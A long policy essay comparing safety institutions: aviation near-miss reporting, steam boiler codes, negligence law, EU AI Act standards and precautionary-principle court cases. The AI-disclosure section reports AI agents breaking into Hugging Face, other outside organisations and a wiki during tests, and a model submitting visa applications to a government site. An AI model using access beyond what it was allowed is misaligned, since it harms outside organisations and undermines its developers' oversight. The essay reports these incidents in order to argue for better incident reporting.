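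Managers paid little attention to the problem. Of the 128 managers in a separate survey, only about a quarter were willing to estimate the industry's rate of compliance, and their average guess was 20%. Those who estimated their own airline's rate put it at 34% on average. Many airlines had set their monitoring software to report an approach only if it broke more than one limit, although their rules required pilots to go around if it broke even one. Pilots could reasonably conclude that managers did not care much about the rule.

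Blajev and Curtis recommended that airlines put no-fault policies in writing and make sure crews understand them. But they expected more from automatic warnings and managers who follow up every unstable landing without punishing anyone. They also wanted the pilot who is not making the decision to call out "unstable" at set heights, then "go-around" if nothing improves. Because these calls are compulsory, a junior pilot can make them without accusing the captain of poor judgement.

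### Late disclosures by AI companies

AI developers have even more reason than pilots to keep quiet about an incident. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that a company that reports an incident suffers the consequences, such as bad publicity, while everyone else benefits from the information. It suggested anonymous reporting as a remedy.

Several disclosures in 2026 came months after the events. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a software platform, in July, other developers looked for similar problems and soon found incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). On 30 July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April.

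In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German wiki that spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that the company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. On 16 September OpenAI published a disclosure procedure and six reports of models acting against their instructions, with the earliest case dating from October 2025.

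In October, Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had sent 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

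These delays do not prove that anyone hid an incident for fear of punishment, because a company may not notice an incident until it searches its records, and it then needs time to work out what happened. In the wiki case, however, OpenAI knew about the event and decided that it did not count. Pilots can also decide that a near miss does not count, but an airline's competitors and passengers do not have to rely on the airline alone, because any crew member can report it to NASA.

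OpenAI's new procedure resembles part of the aviation system. Any employee can flag an incident, and the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline. OpenAI's own staff investigate and decide what to publish, so employees who report incidents still depend on their employer, as the United pilots did in 1974.

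### Proposals for confidential AI reports

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends requiring developers to report near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of serious cases and for trials of safe harbours, which protect a company from legal penalties if it meets stated conditions. California officials had said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, which shows how much a law limited to serious harm can miss.

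Policy writers disagree about whether one system can both require reports and protect the people who make them. Wei and Heim studied nine industries and found that systems rarely combine learning with punishment, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) is more optimistic, and cites a European aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and protection from blame. It proposes a similar approach for serious incidents that companies must report under the EU's AI Act.

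The comparison is imperfect because aviation mainly protects individuals such as pilots and mechanics, whereas an AI company that reports under the Act is protecting itself. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. A legislature would have to decide whether this shield only prevents the report from being used as evidence or also frees the company from liability for the harm. The narrower version is closer to aviation. The FAA waives its own penalties, and only when there has been no accident, so the waiver takes nothing away from injured passengers.

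A similar distinction would suit AI. If a model tried to enter an outside company's system and a safeguard stopped it, the developer could report the attempt in confidence. The developer would have to report a successful break-in to investigators under its own name, because the victim needs to know. The visa applications fall between the two because they reached a real government website but apparently did no damage.

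Confidentiality has critics. A proposal in Independent Australia calls for a public register of AI near misses, including cases in which staff catch a system wrongly rejecting claims for government benefits. People whose claims are handled by such a system have a good argument for knowing which one it was. NASA compromises by publishing the event without the names, but anonymity is harder to preserve in an industry with only a few leading developers. Any competitor could identify the source of a report about an unusual test of an unreleased model. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing narrative with broad categories, each containing enough reports to hide individual ones, but engineers would then lose many of the details that make a report useful.

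### Who could do NASA's job

NASA describes itself as an "honest-broker" independent of employers and the regulator. It has staff who understand flying, and the FAA has a standing policy of rewarding people who use the reporting system. An AI equivalent would need all of this, and few existing bodies come close to meeting these requirements.

Volunteer databases of AI incidents are independent, but Wei and Heim find that they lack industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from a case. They rely heavily on information that is already public. A regulator can demand details from an AI company but may also fine it. The defence department, where Michael works, buys AI systems, so a developer might hesitate to admit problems to it.

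NIST may be the best American agency to collect AI incident reports, since it writes standards and does not punish companies. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 proposed creating or exploring voluntary AI incident reporting at NIST. In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. NIST could not grant immunity on its own, so Congress or the relevant regulators would have to promise not to use the reports for enforcement, as the FAA did with reports sent to NASA.

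The host can come from outside the industry. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for close calls on railways. But a host for AI reports would need staff who can tell a harmless oddity from a serious warning, and most people with that skill have worked for the few companies that would send the reports. It would also have to accept reports from outside those companies. Matias and Zhang point out that people can run publicly available models on their own computers, where the original developer may never learn that something has gone wrong. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and AI may need separate channels for developers' employees, business customers and the public.

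Even with a good reporting system, staff may not report events they have come to see as normal. A pilot who has often landed safely from unstable approaches may see no reason to go around, and an engineer who has often seen a model behave strangely without consequences may likewise decide there is nothing to report. A written list of events that staff must always report would help more than a promise of immunity, provided that someone outside the project checks the company's records for unreported events.

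## Technical standards for steam boilers and for AI

Engineers write technical standards to specify in advance how to build, test or run a product, whereas most of the reports that pilots send to NASA describe something that has already gone wrong. With a standard, a manufacturer who spends more on safety can cite a published rule instead of personal worries. American boiler makers got a national standard in 1915, after decades of explosions, and AI developers in Europe have been waiting for theirs since 2023.

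### Boilers that kept exploding

In the United States, 170 steam boilers exploded in 1880, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The count came from the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, by the historian Fressoz, uses yearly rates for 1882 to 1892 to show that other industrial countries had far fewer explosions relative to their number of boilers.

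| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

Fressoz attributes part of the difference to American sawmills, which were scattered through forests and often ran poor machinery with little supervision. Owners across the country were also running their boilers at higher pressures. The typical working pressure rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

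According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, the Hartford company wrote construction standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' association adopted them the next year. But the agreement was voluntary, so a firm that ignored it could still sell a cheaper boiler.

### Brockton and the code of 1915

The R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, kept a boiler from 1890 in reserve beside its newer ones. The chief engineer, David Rockwell, reportedly distrusted it, but on the cold morning of 20 March 1905 he connected it for extra heat. The plant manager heard a strange humming in the radiators and telephoned the boiler room, where an assistant told him everything was in order. Less than five minutes later the boiler exploded and tore through the wooden building, which caught fire. The National Board, the organisation of American boiler inspectors, puts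 the toll at 58 dead and 150 injured.

Rockwell had private doubts about the old boiler that were hard to act on. A written limit for old boilers would have given him a reason to leave it unlit without having to persuade anyone that he was right.

In 1907, after two years of work by legislators, inspectors and manufacturers, Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules. The first rules were brief. They limited boiler pressure (to 25 pounds per square inch for cast iron) and covered details such as plugs and rivets. Ohio and several cities also passed boiler laws, and manufacturers who sold across state lines soon had to satisfy many inspectors at once. One official remembered seeing a boiler with 22 different stamps.

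ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write a single boiler code. Its members included two boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. Some manufacturers opposed any limit on pressure, and John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. The code came out in 1915 as a book of 114 small pages.

### What changed for a careful manufacturer

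Before 1915, a boiler maker who used thicker plate had to charge more for a benefit that buyers could not see. Once a state adopted the code, his rivals had to meet the same minimum, so he no longer lost sales by meeting it. He could also stop arguing with customers about how strong a boiler needed to be. An inspector checked and stamped the boiler, so a buyer in another state could tell that it was sound. State inspectors founded the National Board in 1919 to make these stamps interchangeable, and by 1924 it had authorised 75 manufacturers to register boilers.

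British insurers also gave boiler owners a financial reason to be careful. They set premiums mainly by the boiler's age, so the owner of an old one like Grover's paid extra to keep it. One company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it, so most of the customer's money went toward visits from an engineer whose employer would have to pay if the boiler exploded.

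By about 2001, according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states had adopted parts of the code by law. The exception was South Carolina, where commercial users of boilers and other pressure equipment had helped to defeat 19 bills in 30 years. The law it passed in 2005 shows how a legislature can use a private standard. New boilers must meet generally accepted national engineering standards, and the state accepts conformity with the ASME code as proof. An insurer's certificate can be evidence of inspection. A manufacturer with an unusual design may still get a permit by showing that the design is probably as safe as one that follows the rules.

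### Other reasons why boilers became safer

Boiler explosions became rare in the United States during the twentieth century, and ASME says equipment built to its code has an outstanding safety record. It gives no explosion rates as evidence, and other changes could explain much of the improvement. Manufacturers had already replaced wrought iron with steel. In the 1930s they began to weld boiler drums and examine the welds with X-rays, and reliable controls for the burner flame became available. Factories also began to buy electricity from power stations, so fewer ran their own small boilers.

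Massachusetts already had boiler rules when a boiler exploded at an ice plant near Pittsfield in December 1910 and killed 17 people. According to newspaper reports collected in US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*, the engineer, William Dunn, had told his son the boiler was not fit to run, but he went to work anyway and died there.

Better figures exist for steamboats. Congress passed a weak safety law for their boilers in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) estimates yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers per mile travelled by a passenger or crew member. The table gives averages of these rates.

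| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1848–52 | 0.82 | 11 |
| 1853–57 | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| 1858–60 | 0.22 | 4.2 |

The explosion rate fell by about 80% before the stronger 1852 law and by about 70% immediately after it. Langlois and his co-authors found that the 1852 law had a dramatic initial effect and the 1838 law did not. They credit much of the earlier improvement to better machinery and more experienced builders. One important device was a pump that kept feeding water to the boilers while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. The deaths in the last row suggest that part of the gain after 1852 did not last, although a few large accidents can shift a three-year average.

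Britain managed without a legal standard for factory boilers until 1902. France had one from 1823, and in 1828 it fixed the thickness of a boiler's wall by an equation:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed a wall 10.2 millimetres thick. Yet in the 1860s both countries had about six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, while the boilers that British insurers inspected had about two. Owners who bought insurance may already have been more careful, but that alone would not explain why the rate for all British boilers fell from the 1870s as insurance spread.

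The insurers' engineers visited five times a year and looked inside the boiler on one of those visits. French state engineers came once a year and inspected only the outside. British insurers thought most explosions came from wear, which a rule about the thickness of a new boiler can delay but not prevent. So the inspections that came with the American code probably mattered at least as much as its text.

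### Tugboats without radios

A company that does what everyone else in its industry does can still be negligent. The best-known American authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when they met a gale off New Jersey, and the last barge in each tow sank. The owners of the barges and the coal argued that the tugs should have taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, which they had passed in fair weather the night before.

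Another tug's master had sheltered at the breakwater that afternoon, after a mildly unfavourable forecast and a slight fall in the barometer. Three more tows followed him in, partly because of his example. Judge Learned Hand thought the first master was perhaps overcautious, but treated the behaviour of all four as unusually good evidence of what prudent sailors would do. The first master's visible caution helped the other three act on doubts they already had, whereas people in the smoke room stayed in their seats because those around them looked calm.

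The evening forecast was worse, and the master of the Montrose admitted that he would have put into port if he had heard it. Only one towing line on the coast supplied its tugs with radio receivers, and the owner of these two tugs did not. The masters had their own sets, but neither worked. Hand wrote that common practice is usually a fair guide to reasonable care but can never be the final test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A receiver was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave tugs warnings they could not get any other way. The court held the tugs liable, though they shared the loss with the barges, whose pumps had failed.

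The decision is slightly weaker than its reputation suggests, because Hand also found no settled custom to overrule, as only some tugs had radios. Later courts have gone further. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people of that age. In 2013 another federal appeals court repeated that even formal industry standards do not settle a negligence case. Following them still helps a defendant, because courts usually count it as evidence of care.

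Under this rule, one cautious company can change its competitors' legal position. If an AI developer adopts a cheap safeguard that works, a court may later ask why the others did not. The argument is much weaker if the safeguard is expensive or unproven. Hand also had the benefit of hindsight, and the tugs' owner learned what the law required only when he ruled.

### The European route for AI

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to choose staff. Providers must manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, are meant to give companies the details in advance. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard has a presumption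 of conformity, which means the authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may choose another method, but it must prove that the method is good enough. South Carolina gives a similar status to the boiler code.

Boiler laws also required inspection by an outside inspector, whereas providers of most high-risk AI systems assess their own products. Purchasers and rivals have less reason to trust these assessments than if an outsider had made them. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticises the lack of independent technical scrutiny.

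The standards are also late. In 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025. Their joint committee missed that date, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedures to try to finish by the end of 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, so companies would have had to comply without knowing which methods the authorities would accept. The EU responded by postponing the rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

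The postponement spares companies an expensive guess but disadvantages those that prepared on time. A firm that was ready in August 2026 has paid for compliance up to 16 months before a rival that waited. The legislature has in effect penalized such firms for responding to a false alarm, and companies may take the next deadline less seriously.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. No harmonised standard existed for these models either, so the Act lets developers use a code of practice to show compliance until one exists. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all such models, and one on safety and security for the most capable. A developer that signs the safety chapter promises to write a safety framework, test its models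 for severe risks and report serious incidents. Signing does not bring a formal presumption of conformity, but the Commission has said it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Unlike the boiler makers who stayed outside the 1889 agreement, Meta gains little freedom by refusing, because the Act still binds it and it must show in another way that it complies.

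### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

Many companies already advertise certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that covers how organisations manage AI. A certified company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, act on what it finds, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside auditor checks that it does these things.

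ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two firms can hold the same certificate even if one accepts ten times as much risk as the other. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate, require any particular test of a model, or stop a company from releasing a dangerous one. Certification also brings no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

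Ziosi and colleagues add that this standard and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address AI built for narrow tasks and largely predate general-purpose models. They also distinguish two meanings of risk in ISO's guidance. The general guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, an effect that can include opportunities. The product safety guidance defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company could therefore manage risks to its own objectives well and still leave people outside the company exposed to harm.

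### Standards without a limit

A boiler inspector could read the pressure gauge and compare the reading with a numerical limit. Most AI standards describe procedures instead, and the European code of practice asks each developer to define the levels of risk it will accept. A cautious engineer can use such a document to insist that the company finish an assessment, but not to show that the result is too dangerous, because her managers chose the limit and can change it.

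Standards for procedures can be useful. Aviation relies on DO-178, which requires engineers to trace each piece of software to a requirement. Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software developed under it. That record depends on how one counts the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the software did what its designers had specified. Aviation engineers also work within a numerical limit on how often an aircraft's critical functions may fail, and AI standards set no such limit.

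Setting a sensible limit requires knowing what makes the product fail. In the early 1830s, some engineers believed that boilers exploded because the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia disproved this with federally funded experiments, which included blowing up test boilers in a quarry. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research, and the government's later efforts to spread the findings, may have done more for safety than the steamboat laws. AI researchers have not yet agreed on measurements that would support a comparable limit, so a committee that wrote one now might limit the wrong quantity.

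### Companies on the committee

Companies help write most technical standards because they employ many of the people who understand the product, but they can also use that role to protect what they already sell. In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built the world's largest gas tank in the middle of Paris. Neighbours protested, but the government had authorised the plant and would have owed him substantial compensation for removing it. The government instead adopted safety rules that such a tank could meet. The rules made the tank safer, but they also made it acceptable to put large gas tanks in cities all over France. A committee that writes AI standards around models already on sale could likewise make those models both safer and more widely accepted.

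Manufacturers sat on the ASME committee too, but so did an insurance engineer, whose industry lost money when boilers exploded. State inspectors later enforced the committee's standards. The standards committees for AI are open to consumer groups and academics, but these can rarely afford to send as many people as a large company. The AI committees have no counterpart to the boiler insurers, who had thousands of policies at stake and their own records of what went wrong.

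### When a minimum becomes a ceiling

A standard can also make further caution look excessive. An engineer who wants another month of testing may hear that the product already meets the standard and that no competitor does more. French boiler owners who complied with the rules had legal protection, although critics pointed out in 1830 that most accidents came from poor maintenance, which the rules did little to address.

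In the earlier worked example, with a false-alarm penalty of 5 and a penalty for inaction of 20, a precaution was worth taking when the risk was above about 17%. If a court treats compliance with the standard as a complete defence, the penalty for inaction disappears for anything the standard omits, and the threshold rises to 40%. The rule in *The T.J. Hooper* keeps some of that penalty, though a presumption of conformity reduces the penalty, at least in dealings with the regulator.

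A strict minimum standard sometimes encourages people to exceed it. The French equation required thicker walls for wider boilers, which made large ones expensive. Fressoz thinks this helped to inspire Julien Belleville's boiler, which heated water in narrow tubes. Belleville advertised it as explosion-proof, and the Royal Navy bought it for its cruisers in the 1890s. He could advertise it that way because the rule dealt with a physical danger that a better design could remove. An AI developer that has to document its risk assessment has no similar reason to invent a safer model.

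Frequent revision also keeps a minimum standard from becoming outdated. By 2001 the ASME code had grown from 114 pages to more than 16,000, and more than 800 volunteers were working on it at any one time. AI standards would need much faster revision to keep up with new models, but the European committee had not finished its first set more than two years after the Commission asked for it.

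## The precautionary principle in European courts

European Union (EU) law lets an authority restrict a product while scientists still disagree about whether it does harm. The manufacturer can sue, so the authority needs a defence that does not require proof of harm. EU judges have based that defence on the precautionary principle, most prominently in disputes over an antibiotic in animal feed and pesticides that may kill bees.

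### From one treaty article to a set of conditions

The EU's treaties mention the precautionary principle only once, as a basis for environmental policy in what is now Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. They do not define it. The courts have also applied it to measures protecting human health, including those within farm policy.

The fullest official guidance is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission, the EU's executive, may rely on the principle only after someone has identified a possible harm and scientists have evaluated it as completely as they can but still cannot settle how large the risk is. Whether society should accept that risk is then a political decision. Officials may ban the product, pay for research, warn the public or do nothing. Any action they take must meet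 several conditions.

| Condition | What the authority has to do |
|---|---|
| Proportionality | Match the measure to the level of protection it has chosen, consider milder options, and not aim for zero risk |
| Consistency | Treat the risk much as it treats similar risks for which it has full data |
| Attention to costs | Compare the benefits and costs of acting with those of not acting, and give health more weight than money |
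| Review | Keep studying the risk, and change the measure if the evidence changes |

The authority must also treat comparable products alike, wherever they come from. The Commission wanted to stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism.

The review condition is weaker than it looks because it sets no date. A measure can stay in force for as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk seems too high. The authority can make the producer responsible for supplying better data, but a company that has lost its market has less reason to pay for studies.

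Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so their makers carry the burden of proof. For other products, an authority may shift the burden to the producer case by case but not as a general rule, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*.

### The ban on virginiamycin

For many years farmers mixed small doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals gain weight faster and eat less. One of these antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. It belongs to the streptogramins, a family of drugs that doctors can use against dangerous infections. The worry was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, for instance through food.

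Denmark acted first, using a safeguard clause in EU law to ban the additive virginiamycin temporarily on its own territory. Its veterinary laboratory had warned that virginiamycin could make bacteria resistant to the whole streptogramin family of drugs. The laboratory admitted that there was no acute threat, because Danish doctors did not yet use these drugs, but they might need to later. Pfizer took legal action against the Danish government (Riley, 1998, *Pfizer threatens EU over antibiotics*).

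The Commission asked its scientific committee on animal nutrition for advice, and in July 1998 the committee concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and that the Danish data did not justify a ban. It said a full assessment would have to wait until someone had measured how much resistance passes from livestock. Days later Denmark submitted the results of an experiment on live rats. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes these results as new evidence of transfer from animals to people, but the committee replied only that they contained no new information.

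That December the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics anyway. These were half of the eight antibiotic additives on the European market, and European Sources Online put the likely loss to the industry at €180 million a year. Critics also said the ban would put EU farmers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors who could still use the additives.

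Pfizer asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court), the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the ban. Pfizer lost in September 2002 and had to pay the Council's legal costs.

### Why ministers could depart from the advice

In the court's view, the committee's members had scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, so they could advise on the risk but not decide whether Europeans should accept it. Segnana agrees with this division of labour. An authority that rejects such advice must still explain why, and its reasons must be at a scientific level "at least commensurate" with the advice.

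The Council satisfied this test partly by applying the committee's own analysis to a broader question. The committee had considered whether Danish patients were in immediate danger, while ministers were deciding whether to protect the long-term effectiveness of a family of drugs across the EU. Resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it has spread. Ministers could also cite several studies linking the additive to resistance in people. According to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended in 1997 and 1998 that the use of such additives end.

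Pfizer replied that Danish doctors were treating the relevant infections successfully, that newer antibiotics would work if streptogramins failed, and that the resistant bacteria harmed only patients with weak immune systems. The judges thought that doctors needed a choice of antibiotics and that protecting such patients was a legitimate aim.

Pfizer also accused the authorities of pursuing zero risk. The court agreed that this would have been unlawful, since nobody can prove that an additive carries no risk. An authority may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, one that rests on "mere conjecture". The data available when it acts must support some probability of harm, although they need not prove that harm will occur. Virginiamycin met this standard because researchers had observed resistance and had evidence of how it might spread, even though nobody knew how often it spread.

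In practice, the court applied its conditions leniently. The authorities should normally have obtained a reasoned scientific opinion on the rat experiment, and the committee's brief reply did not count as one. The judges excused this because the authorities already knew enough to interpret the experiment. In a parallel case brought by another manufacturer, Alpharma, the court upheld the ban on bacitracin zinc although nobody had asked the committee about that drug. Judges in such cases look only for a manifest error or an abuse of power. The duty to give scientific reasons probably improved how the authorities documented their decisions more than it limited what they could decide.

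### Neonicotinoids and the burden of proof

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. In March 2012 *Science* published two studies suggesting that ordinary doses could seriously weaken colonies of honeybees and bumblebees. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority to reassess three of the chemicals. In January 2013 the agency reported high acute risks to bees from some uses, for example through dust that drifts during sowing, and found many gaps in the data. That May the Commission banned most uses on about 100 crops and all use by amateur gardeners, but still allowed treatment in greenhouses and spraying after flowering.

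In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a 2018 lower-court ruling against Bayer. Under the judgment, the Commission may reopen a pesticide's approval at any time, even without new scientific findings. To restrict the pesticide, the Commission must supply solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt about whether the product still meets the approval criteria. The burden of proof then shifts to the producer, which has to show that the product does meet them. The court rejected Bayer's argument that the Commission should need stronger evidence against a product it had already approved.

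The company also wanted time to fill the gaps with new studies. The judges held that the Commission need not wait for research in progress or carry out an exhaustive assessment. The lower court had accepted that ending the agency's assessment at the end of 2012 might leave officials unable to rule out some risks that did not exist. EU law therefore lets regulators act sooner, at a known risk of some false alarms.

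The dispute over spraying leaves shows how much evidence the court requires before it treats a risk as more than hypothetical. The food safety agency had assessed treated seeds and granules but not sprays, so the Commission had to show it could reasonably assume that sprays posed similar risks. It suggested two ways the chemical might spread through a plant. The judges rejected the argument that it might move down from the leaves, because the studies on both sides were too weak. But they accepted that spray could fall on the soil and that the roots could then take it up, and this was enough to uphold the restriction.

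In Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021), a Bayer spokesperson complained that the verdict seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. That is roughly true of opening a review, which needs no new evidence, but it exaggerates the Commission's freedom to impose a ban, since the Commission still had to give scientific grounds for reasonable doubt.

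### Less room under world trade law

The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health normally requires members to base measures in these areas on adequate scientific evidence. When the relevant evidence is insufficient, Article 5(7) allows a government to act provisionally on the information it has, but the government must seek more and review the measure within a reasonable period. The European Commission interprets "provisionally" as depending on scientific progress, not on a fixed time limit.

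The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has interpreted the organisation's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health as leaving less room for precaution than EU courts allow. In 1998 it held that the precautionary principle did not exempt the EU from basing its ban on hormone-treated beef on a risk assessment. In a 2003 dispute over Japanese restrictions on American apples, it held that the agreement's exception for provisional measures applies only when there is too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. If scientists have studied a risk for years without agreeing, a government could therefore win in an EU court but lose a trade dispute over the same measure.

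### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone. It requires regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. But regulation can create the same kinds of danger, for example by delaying a medicine or leading people to switch to a worse substitute. Doing nothing leaves the original danger in place. Since every option carries some risk of serious harm, a principle that forbids all such risks forbids every option.

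Suppose a new pesticide has a 10% chance of causing 100 units of harm, and the older product farmers would use instead has a 5% chance of causing 120. Using no pesticide might ruin the harvest. The strong principle forbids all three options. The older product has a lower expected harm than the new one (6 units compared with 10), but this comparison is possible only if someone has estimated the harm from the older product. Sunstein thought people believe the principle gives clear answers because they notice one danger, often a vivid or new one, and overlook the others.

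Defenders of EU law can reject Sunstein's starting point. The European Commission accepts doing nothing as a legitimate response, rules out aiming for zero risk and requires officials to compare the drawbacks of acting and not acting. Sunstein did not object to weak versions of the principle, which say only that a lack of certainty is no excuse for inaction. He thought they were close to a truism and useful mainly against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm. That use is more important than he suggested, since large companies spent years in court arguing that the authorities should have waited for better evidence.

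EU law is sometimes stronger than this reply suggests. Once the Commission concludes that a pesticide no longer meets the approval criteria, the regulation obliges it to withdraw or amend the approval. The duty to compare costs is also easy to satisfy. In the Bayer case, the lower court held that the Commission needed only to have acquainted itself with the likely effects. The court accepted an internal note summarising, among other material, the main findings of an industry study, even though the Commission acknowledged in the note that it had no complete overview of the alternative pesticides. The judges reasoned that nobody would need the precautionary principle if all the consequences were known. That justifies accepting inexact figures, but it is a poor reason to leave out the likely substitutes. Sunstein's objection therefore fails against the Commission's written conditions but has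 some force against the way courts apply them.

### Whose losses the doctrine reduces

The doctrine mainly protects public authorities. A restriction remains lawful even if the product later proves harmless, as long as the evidence at the time supported it. This also protects public money from damages claims. By 2021 stricter rules had replaced the 2013 restrictions, so Bayer's remaining reason to appeal was that a win might help it claim damages. Officials still have to face angry farmers and foreign governments, and the company and its customers bear most of the cost of an unnecessary restriction.

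It is hard to tell how much this protection encourages authorities to act. The Commission tightened the neonicotinoid rules 12 days after its 2018 court victory, but it must have prepared the change before it knew the result.

A company that withdraws a product alone gains little. If Pfizer had voluntarily withdrawn virginiamycin, farmers could have bought any of seven other antibiotic additives. The EU ban also removed three of those, which reduced Pfizer's competitive disadvantage but did not end it. An employee who urges withdrawal gains even less, because the precautionary principle guides public authorities and does not stop a private employer from dismissing her.

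The Bayer ruling may indirectly help someone who wants a company to do more tests. The Commission does not have to wait for a company to fill gaps in its data, so that person can argue that doing the studies before a review begins would protect sales.

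## Official scientific assessments of the ozone layer and of AI

The European ministers who banned virginiamycin had to explain in court why they had departed from the advice of their own scientific committee. When such a committee shares officials' concern, they can cite its findings instead of defending their own judgement. In the 1970s and 1980s, official panels of scientists reviewed the theory that a group of common industrial gases was destroying the ozone layer. Governments have since set up similar panels on climate change and AI.

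### Rowland and Molina's warning

In June 1974 Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs seemed ideal for refrigerators and spray cans because they are neither poisonous nor flammable and hardly react with anything. This stability also lets them last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, comes free again and breaks up another, perhaps 100,000 times.

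Rowland called publicly for a ban, and the industry attacked him for it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning*, the president of an aerosol company suggested in 1977 that the KGB was orchestrating the criticism of CFCs. Organizers of some professional meetings invited Rowland to speak and then quietly withdrew the invitation. He kept his post and his research grants, and the National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978. But for the next decade government and industry panels rarely asked him to take part.

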